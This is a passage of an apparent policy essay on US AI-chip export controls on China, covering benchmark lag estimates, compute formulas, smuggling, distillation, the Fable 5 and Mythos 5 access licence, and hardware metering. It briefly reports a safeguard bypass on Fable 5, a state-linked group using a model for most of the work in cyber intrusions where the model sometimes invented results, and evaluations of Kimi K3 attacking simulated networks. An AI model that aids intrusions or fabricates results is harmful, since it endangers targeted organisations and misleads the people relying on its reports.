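| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 per cent | 74 per cent | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 per cent | 90 per cent | 2.7 |
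| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79 per cent | 46 per cent | 4.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78 per cent | 44 per cent | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (finding and exploiting software flaws) | 71 per cent | 32 per cent | 5.2 |

Developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or by buying data that resemble it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many laboratories routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. American laboratories do this too, so public test scores can overstate any developer's progress. Private tests reveal the problem only if the developer has had no chance to see them.

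CAISI developed PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself, which leaves the results open to criticism. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered the uncharitable reading that the US government had found American models best on tests only it could run. The commenter added that a tester can skew results by overlooking faults that hurt some models more than others, and would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

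As precautions, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro did nearly as badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which belong to a private foundation. Epoch AI's index is stronger evidence, because Epoch is independent of the government and still placed V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5, which means the model is between 8.5 and 10.5 months behind.

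CAISI's figure of eight months is a good estimate for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole. CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but Epoch AI gave higher scores to GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models released a little earlier that April. Kimi K2.6 was about five to six months behind.

### Percentages and cyber tests

Other comparisons give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 per cent.

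Such figures can't be converted into months of lag. Scores on any test bunch together as models approach 100 per cent, so a small difference near the top can reflect a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by only six points on GPQA-Diamond, but V4 Pro got 10 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5.5. A percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

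The lag seems longest on cyber tasks when the comparison is with the newest American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models.

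### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model led some people to conclude that the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

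*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compares several ways of measuring China's lag.

| Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, comparing the two countries' trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
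| Epoch AI's index, comparing the two countries' trends | 6.1 |
| Forecast of how long China will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

The first four figures are based on when American models were as good as Kimi K3. The last depends on a forecast of when a Chinese model will be as good as one that Anthropic announced in April 2026. People who quote a lag rarely say which kind they mean.

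The two indexes differ because 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis score comes from office-style tasks that a model does by itself and short programming problems, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI also uses hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks left out cyber security, chemistry, biology and very long texts. The Artificial Analysis figure may be the better guide to how useful a model is to programmers, but Epoch AI's is better for judging whether a rival has been denied general capability, because Moonshot couldn't choose the tests.

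Another blogger, thezvi, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and guessed six, but cautioned that "the months are denser now". American models improve faster than they used to, so a five-month lag in 2026 covers more progress than it did in 2023. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards, which means a five-month lag has grown from 2.5 points to nearly 6.

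Measures based on release dates also miss models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 thought American companies were holding back their best models because they worried about misuse, and were testing models for safety longer than Chinese companies did. If so, the American lead is longer than it looks from the published scores.

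Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Part of the drop was due to a change in Artificial Analysis's method. By late November its successor, K3.1 Pro, trailed the latest models of most large American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and predicts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months.

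### From a shortage of compute to a lag in months

A simple formula connects the shortage of compute with the lag in models. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had

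12 × ln(5) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 7 months

earlier. Cutting the rival's compute in half again adds only about three months.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- **A model's quality depends only on effective compute.** Better data, or answers copied from a stronger model, would shorten the lag.
- **Compute grows equally fast in both countries.** If China's grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, the lag would lengthen by about 2.3 months every year.
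- **Both countries use equally good methods.** The lag would be longer if American companies kept their best ones secret.
- **Both put the same share of their compute into their best model.** A company with few chips can concentrate them on one project.

The sixfold ratio between the American and Chinese compute totals gives a lag of 8 months, and ratios from three to ten give lags of 5 to 10 months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of 7 months. This match doesn't show that the shortage of chips explains the lag. China's compute is so uncertain that the formula can fit almost any lag Epoch AI has measured since 2024, and other causes could produce a lag of the same length.

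The formula does much worse on individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and that OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, released three months earlier. A sixteenfold gap in compute should mean a lag of at least a year, but K2 Thinking was about seven months behind the American record. The American company xAI may have used 120 times as much compute as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored less than a point higher. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot got much more from each operation than xAI did, through better methods, copied answers or closer attention to the tests.

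### What the lag would have been without controls

The formula can still give a sense of scale. In the six months to May 2026, BIS received applications to send 3.4 million chips to China. The table counts each chip as one H100 and compares four scenarios, all starting from a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Situation in spring 2026 | China's compute (millions) | American advantage | Lag in the formula |
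|---|---|---|---|
| China also has all the chips applied for | 6.2 | 2.2 to 2.8 times | 3.5 to 4.5 months |
| As ChinaTalk estimates | 2.8 | 6 times | 8 months |
| No smuggled or rented chips | 1.4 | 14 times | 12 months |
| Chinese-made chips only | 0.9 | 21 times | 14 months |

In the first row, the lower figures assume that American customers lose the chips China gains, and the higher figures assume that Nvidia and AMD make extra chips for China. By these figures, the controls account for about half of an eight-month lag, and perfect enforcement against smuggling and renting would have lengthened the lag by less than four months. Applicants may have asked for more chips than they wanted because they expected BIS to cut their requests. But without controls, Chinese companies could have bought freely since 2022. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the controls might matter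 if chips were the main constraint, and there are reasons to think they weren't the only one.

Chinese companies took 18 months to match GPT-4, which is the longest lag in Epoch AI's data and also the earliest. GPT-4 came out five months after the first American rule, when Chinese companies had large stocks of A100s and could still buy the A800 and H800. Much of the delay must therefore have had causes other than a chip shortage, such as OpenAI's longer experience with large models and its willingness to spend heavily on one. Epoch AI's current index leaves out models from before 2023, so it doesn't measure the lag before the controls began.

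Chinese companies have also had less money to spend. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Mint, thinks China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030 because the developers of more than 1,100 language models are in a price war. A company that earns little from its models would buy fewer chips than OpenAI even without the controls.

McGuire thought China equalled or surpassed the United States in talent. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disagrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

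But the controls may be partly responsible for that weakness. Qian reports that the shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, because they have less freedom to try out ideas there. Some of the lag that seems due to a lack of people may therefore be an indirect effect of the chip shortage.

Qian gives little weight to China's supposed advantages in electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but can't use it for computing without chips. Its surveillance system collects a great deal of data, but American and Chinese companies train their models largely on the same public web pages, only about 1.1 per cent of which are in Chinese. After this first stage of training, developers increasingly improve models with specialised exercises and examples, and China's industry for producing those is young.

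Distillation and leakage, by contrast, make the measured lag shorter than it would otherwise be. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That is more than ten times the number it reported in February. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled or rented chips make up more than half of China's compute. A short lag is therefore weak evidence about what strict controls would do, because China has never faced them.

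### Companies that face no chip ban

One way to check how much of the lag is due to the controls is to compare Chinese developers with companies that trail OpenAI and Anthropic but face no chip restrictions. The table compares each company's best model, using Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026.

| Company | Country | Model | Score | Months behind the American record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
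| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 to 6.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 to 7.8 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 to 20 |

The three Chinese companies are about as far behind as Google, xAI and Meta, which can buy any chip Nvidia sells. Epoch AI's margins of error are around two points either way, so the order of the first six is not very reliable. A lag of five to eight months is evidently normal for large developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

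This makes it hard to attribute the Chinese lag to the ban, but it doesn't show that the ban had no effect. The American companies reached these scores while also running search engines, social networks or other large services on their chips, and Google's best score came from its smaller, cheaper line of models. With unrestricted access to chips, one of the Chinese companies might have joined the two leaders. Mistral, which faces no ban but has far less money than the American companies, is the furthest behind, so being allowed to buy chips isn't enough without the money to do so.

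The comparison and the formula give estimates ranging from almost no effect to about four months. The effect is uncertain mainly because no Chinese company has had both OpenAI's budget and unlimited access to chips. The controls have probably lengthened the lag by a few months, and there is no good evidence that they lengthened it by years.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese developers have complained about chips since at least 2024, when DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng called the bans his main problem. More detailed accounts appeared after BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, mostly from people who wouldn't be named.

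Moonshot rents chips to train its models and prefers foreign providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). It has released a major model every six months since July 2025. If it loses all access to computing abroad, it expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more, because it couldn't find enough capacity in China. Its next large model, Kimi K4, might then come out around mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3.

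If Moonshot is right about K4, a cut-off would add about six months to its lag, which is probably more than the controls had added for China as a whole by the summer. Moonshot may avoid part of that delay, because it has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A source told Reuters that better American defences against distillation had delayed the release, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released a model with 750 billion parameters and claimed that a new design let it perform as well as a model three or four times as large. Moonshot has also found it harder to collect answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and has turned to Google's and Meta's.

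Employees have reasons to exaggerate outside causes for a late product, but the sources' accounts fit ChinaTalk's figures for how much China rents, and a company preparing to sell shares or raise money has little to gain from telling reporters that its next model will be a year late. Both companies lost chips and distilled data at about the same time, so we can't tell from their delays which loss set them back more.

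### Experiments, users and cost

A developer short of chips can protect its best model by giving up other things. Suppose an American company puts 10 per cent of its compute into its largest training run, and a Chinese company with a sixth as much compute puts in 30 per cent. The Chinese run is then half the size of the American one, and the formula gives a lag of only three months. But the Chinese company has only about an eighth as much compute left for everything else, because the American company has more by a factor of

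(0.9 × 6) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7.7.

The remaining compute is used partly for experiments, and researchers who can run fewer of them find fewer improvements to put into the next model. The effect therefore appears in later models, and a test of the current one can't detect it. Developers also need a growing share of their compute for work that follows the first stage of training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that this work took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while the first stage's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent.

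It is even harder to reduce the compute needed to serve users, because the model uses compute for every answer. Zhipu has limited new customers and DeepSeek has placed limits on V4-Pro, as companies would in a compute shortage, even if their models were only slightly behind.

Benchmark scores usually don't reflect how many chips a model needs to produce its answers, and Kimi K3 may be unusually expensive to serve. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 argues, based on industry comments, that some American models with similar scores are only about half that size. Thezvi adds that Moonshot measured K3's scores at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 typically writes much more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

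Prices don't reflect the chip shortage either. CAISI compared what DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, cost to solve the same tasks. V4 Pro was up to 53 per cent cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41 per cent more expensive on the other two. DeepSeek could charge so little partly because V4 is efficient, and perhaps partly because competition in China keeps prices low. But the low price was of limited use to customers while DeepSeek didn't have enough chips to serve them all.

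## What the case says about denying AI to others

The controls on China tested one policy against one rival. BIS changed the rules almost every year, left lawful routes open and never named a level of AI that China must not reach. The record doesn't establish the premises behind two general conclusions that people draw from the case: that nobody can deny AI to a determined buyer, and that whatever slowed China would stop a weaker opponent.

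### From failure against China to failure everywhere

The pessimistic argument goes:

1. The United States tried to keep advanced AI from China.
2. China got it anyway, usually within months.
3. Other countries and groups could get it by the same means.

Conclusion: export controls can't deny AI to anyone who badly wants it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should regulate AI better at home. Chatham House similarly advises governments to assume that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but it wants more kinds of control.

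The third premise is the weakest, because China is among the hardest countries to deny AI to. Its own chipmakers supplied about a third of its compute in spring 2026. Three of its companies could order $16 billion of chips in three months, its engineers could redesign a model around slow connections, and its government could respond to new controls by withholding rare earths. Few small states could do any of this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that keeping up with the best developers costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. They add that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models. A small state would struggle to keep up even if it could smuggle chips as well as China does.

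But a small state or a criminal group may not want to keep up, and less ambitious aims need far fewer chips. The table assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of full speed during training and that each parameter of a finished model takes up one byte.

| Aim | H100s needed | A comparable number in the China record |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations in 60 days | About 49,000 | About 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites |
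| Repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in two months | About 2,000 | 2,400 that one broker sold to an appliance maker |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | About 35 | 56 that Chinese universities and institutes bought in about six months |

The last figure is consistent with *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which estimates that one copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Thirty-five H100s use about 45 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few dozen American homes. Their combined TPP is less than 5 per cent of the limit in BIS's remote-access rule, so a foreign data centre could rent them out without reaching that limit.

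A small state cut off from chips would be much less likely than China to train a leading model, so China's experience makes denial look harder than it would be in that case. But a criminal group that only wants to run an existing model would be harder to stop than China, because it needs so few chips. These calculations show what a group with money and competent engineers could do, not that any group has done it.

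### From delay in China to denial elsewhere

Supporters of controls can reason in the opposite direction:

1. The controls slowed even China.
2. They did so by withholding something that China needed and couldn't easily replace.
3. Governments can find something similar to withhold in other cases.

Conclusion: denial can work against other rivals, and for other parts of AI.

The evidence for the first premise is thin, since estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about four months. The third premise has a deeper problem, which is that chips are unusually easy to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

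- Governments can detect large numbers of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with heavy cooling.
- The owner of a chip can exclude other people from it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users can't use the same computing power at the same time.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- A few companies dominate the main steps of production.

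The record since 2022 supports all four, with qualifications. Data centres are easy to find, but single chips aren't, as the Megaspeed case showed. A data centre's owner can exclude a Chinese company but may prefer to rent to it. BIS measured arithmetic speed accurately but overlooked memory, so Nvidia could sell China a chip that was good for inference. Concentrated production has been the most dependable of the four, and it has worked best for EUV machines, which only one company makes.

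Published methods have none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method whose spread the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. In the 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software until the government largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000.

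Skilled people are hard to control because officials have no good measure of talent and, in a free country, can't do much to stop researchers from changing jobs or sharing ideas.

A model's weights, its trained parameters, fall somewhere between chips and methods. The developer can decide who uses them while they stay on its servers, but after a leak or a public release, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The 80 terabytes of storage that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in suitcases would have held 28 copies of Kimi K3, one of the largest published models.

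### Keeping a lead and keeping a capability out of reach

A government may want to stay ahead of a rival, or to keep the rival from ever having a particular capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself. The second aim gets harder every year because the compute needed for a given capability falls.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 training operations today, and that better methods triple the efficiency of training each year. After three years it takes

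10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations,

which is close to the 3.3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The next table converts these amounts into chips, again at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Years from today | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 49,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 600 |

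A project that would fill a large data centre today would thus fit, four years later, under the limit of about 760 H100s that BIS set for remote access. To stop such projects, BIS would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more harmless customers each time.

The threefold rate is an assumption, but it agrees with one pair of models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with less than a sixth as many, which implies that training efficiency improved at least 2.9 times a year. Other pairs imply very different rates. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched the three-month-older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic with about an eighth of the training compute. Methods don't improve that fast across the field, so most of that difference must come from how the two companies worked, or from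 distillation. At Amodei's older estimate of 1.68 times a year, the fall to 3.7 × 10^24 operations would take more than six years instead of three.

Even a temporary delay is valuable if defenders use the time. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI systems may already be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case a delay of a few months would achieve little.

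Better methods don't erode a lead, because the leader benefits from them too. Chinese models stayed between four and nine months behind American records from late 2024 to mid-2026, while the compute needed for any given score fell steeply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI disappear, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. Abiri's doubts about the value of leads are better founded, since being six months ahead doesn't protect a country from what a rival can do with last year's model.

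The China record is therefore fairly encouraging about keeping a lead, though it can't show how much of the lead the controls produced. It offers almost no evidence that controls can keep a fixed level of general capability out of a rival's reach. In Epoch AI's comparison up to February 2026, Chinese companies passed each American record within 18 months.

Calculations like these also assume that capability comes mainly from large training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this assumption was failing because good text was running short and companies were getting better results by letting models reason for longer. If so, more companies might reach the frontier in ways that a regulator counting training operations would miss. Developers have since moved much of their compute from pre-training to later stages, as Caputo expected, but they still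 want as many chips as they can get. The change has therefore weakened rules that count training operations more than rules that restrict chips.

### When a denied rival publishes its models

Most leading American companies keep their weights secret, while many Chinese companies publish theirs. This affects every other country and group that Washington might want to keep from having advanced AI:

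1. The United States withholds chips and models from a third party.
2. A Chinese company trains a model with the capability in question.
3. The company publishes the weights.
4. The third party downloads them and needs only enough chips to run them.

The third party then gets the capability without training anything, about as soon as China does. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. By the calculations above, a criminal group that could never assemble 49,000 chips could get the capability with 35 chips after a wait of about four months.

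Details of the British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, suggest that the wait is longer for the most dangerous skills. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In another test, models had to produce working attacks on 41 recent flaws in browser software. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choice, which K3 never managed and the best closed models did about 20 times.

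K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who downloads K3, by contrast, runs it without any company monitoring how they use it.

Running a model at scale still takes chips, and Sastry and colleagues note that a popular model needs thousands of them. A government that wants AI assistants in every ministry, or a company with millions of customers, gains little from free weights if it can't get the chips to run them. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a country can use a model it already has, as DeepSeek found with V4-Pro.

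The need for many chips is a weaker barrier to crime and espionage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a realistic simulated attack cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of the company's models against about 30 organisations and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, but an operation of this size doesn't need a national stock of chips.

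Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing open models. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might do so if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that customers like open models because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of models customers have already downloaded, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get later ones. How long the United States can deny AI to third parties now depends partly on what Chinese companies choose to publish.

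### Licences for models

The US government has tried twice to control models as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took full effect, would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It was based on the assumptions that a rival denied chips would try to get finished models instead, and that closed developers would be the only source worth guarding. If training efficiency tripled each year, models as capable as those the rule was meant to cover would soon have fallen below the threshold.

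In June 2026, the US government restricted access to models that were already running. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreigners working in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

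The government gave no specific reason. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help carry out cyber attacks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had used Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

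Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so. If the objection was right, the order withheld only what foreigners could get elsewhere.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department reserved the right to impose them again. The department had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners first.

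Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating access to a model as an export is new for the department. The department's letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Hoefer asks whether the exported item would be the weights, the act of answering a question or the capability itself. The weights never left Anthropic's control. BIS faced a similar difficulty with rented chips, which stay in place while a foreign customer uses them.

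The order assumed, as the chip controls had clearly shown, that a rival who can't import a technology may still use it over a network. It was very effective at excluding users. Anthropic cut off every user in the world within hours, whereas BIS needed four years to restrict rented chips and can't recall smuggled ones. In this sense, a model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withhold than a chip.

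That advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret and nobody publishes an equal model. The order was also crude, since it cut off Americans and allied governments along with any adversary. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the likely reaction with the history of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States degraded the civilian signal, and it kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by building or reviving their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Castro and Huang make the same argument about China and chips, but the GPS example shows that allies may also pay for a substitute if Washington can switch off the original.

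### Chips that report their own use, and treaties

Other proposals would build the controls into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 such mechanisms, some of which already exist. Cloud companies keep records of who used which chips, and software that examines power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers tested the software in cooperative data centres and haven't systematically tried it on operators who disguise their work.

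The more ambitious idea is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations and stops the chip at a limit. An H100 already counts some of its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so the chip's owner can reach them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

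These proposals are based on the lesson from the smuggling cases that checks at the point of sale are not enough. They also assume that a few friendly companies will still design and make most of the world's chips when the meters are ready. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. Like location checks, meters would do little about chips already in use, and Huawei has no reason to install them at Washington's request. Ansari doesn't expect any chip to withstand a determined government, and recommends designs that reveal tampering so that inspectors can follow up, as they do with nuclear material.

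Treaties would give Huawei and Beijing a reason to take part. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for a secure-chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an international agency to check compliance. Another proposal, by Ramiah and colleagues, would register chips and cap their operations so that governments could pause AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for creating the ability to halt all frontier development and eventually using it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction if development continues on its present course.

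All three plans rely on compute being the part of AI that governments can count and withhold. The record of US export controls on China supports this for large clusters, but it is a poor guide to whether a treaty would work. The United States acted against China's wishes, and Chinese dealers could sell smuggled chips openly because they broke no Chinese law. Under a treaty, China would be obliged to stop them, and its police and customs officers would enforce the limits instead of ignoring them. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could use its domestic chip industry, which few countries have.

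A treaty limit on training operations would also become less effective as methods improved. Metered chips might take five and a half years at the earliest. If efficiency tripled every year until then, a developer who stayed within the limit could train a model that would take about 420 times as many operations today. Governments could lower the limit regularly, but they would have to watch more chips each time. They could also restrict research into better methods, and Barnett and Scher's plans include protecting algorithmic secrets. But restricting research worldwide would mean controlling ideas, which the US government tried to do with encryption and eventually gave up.
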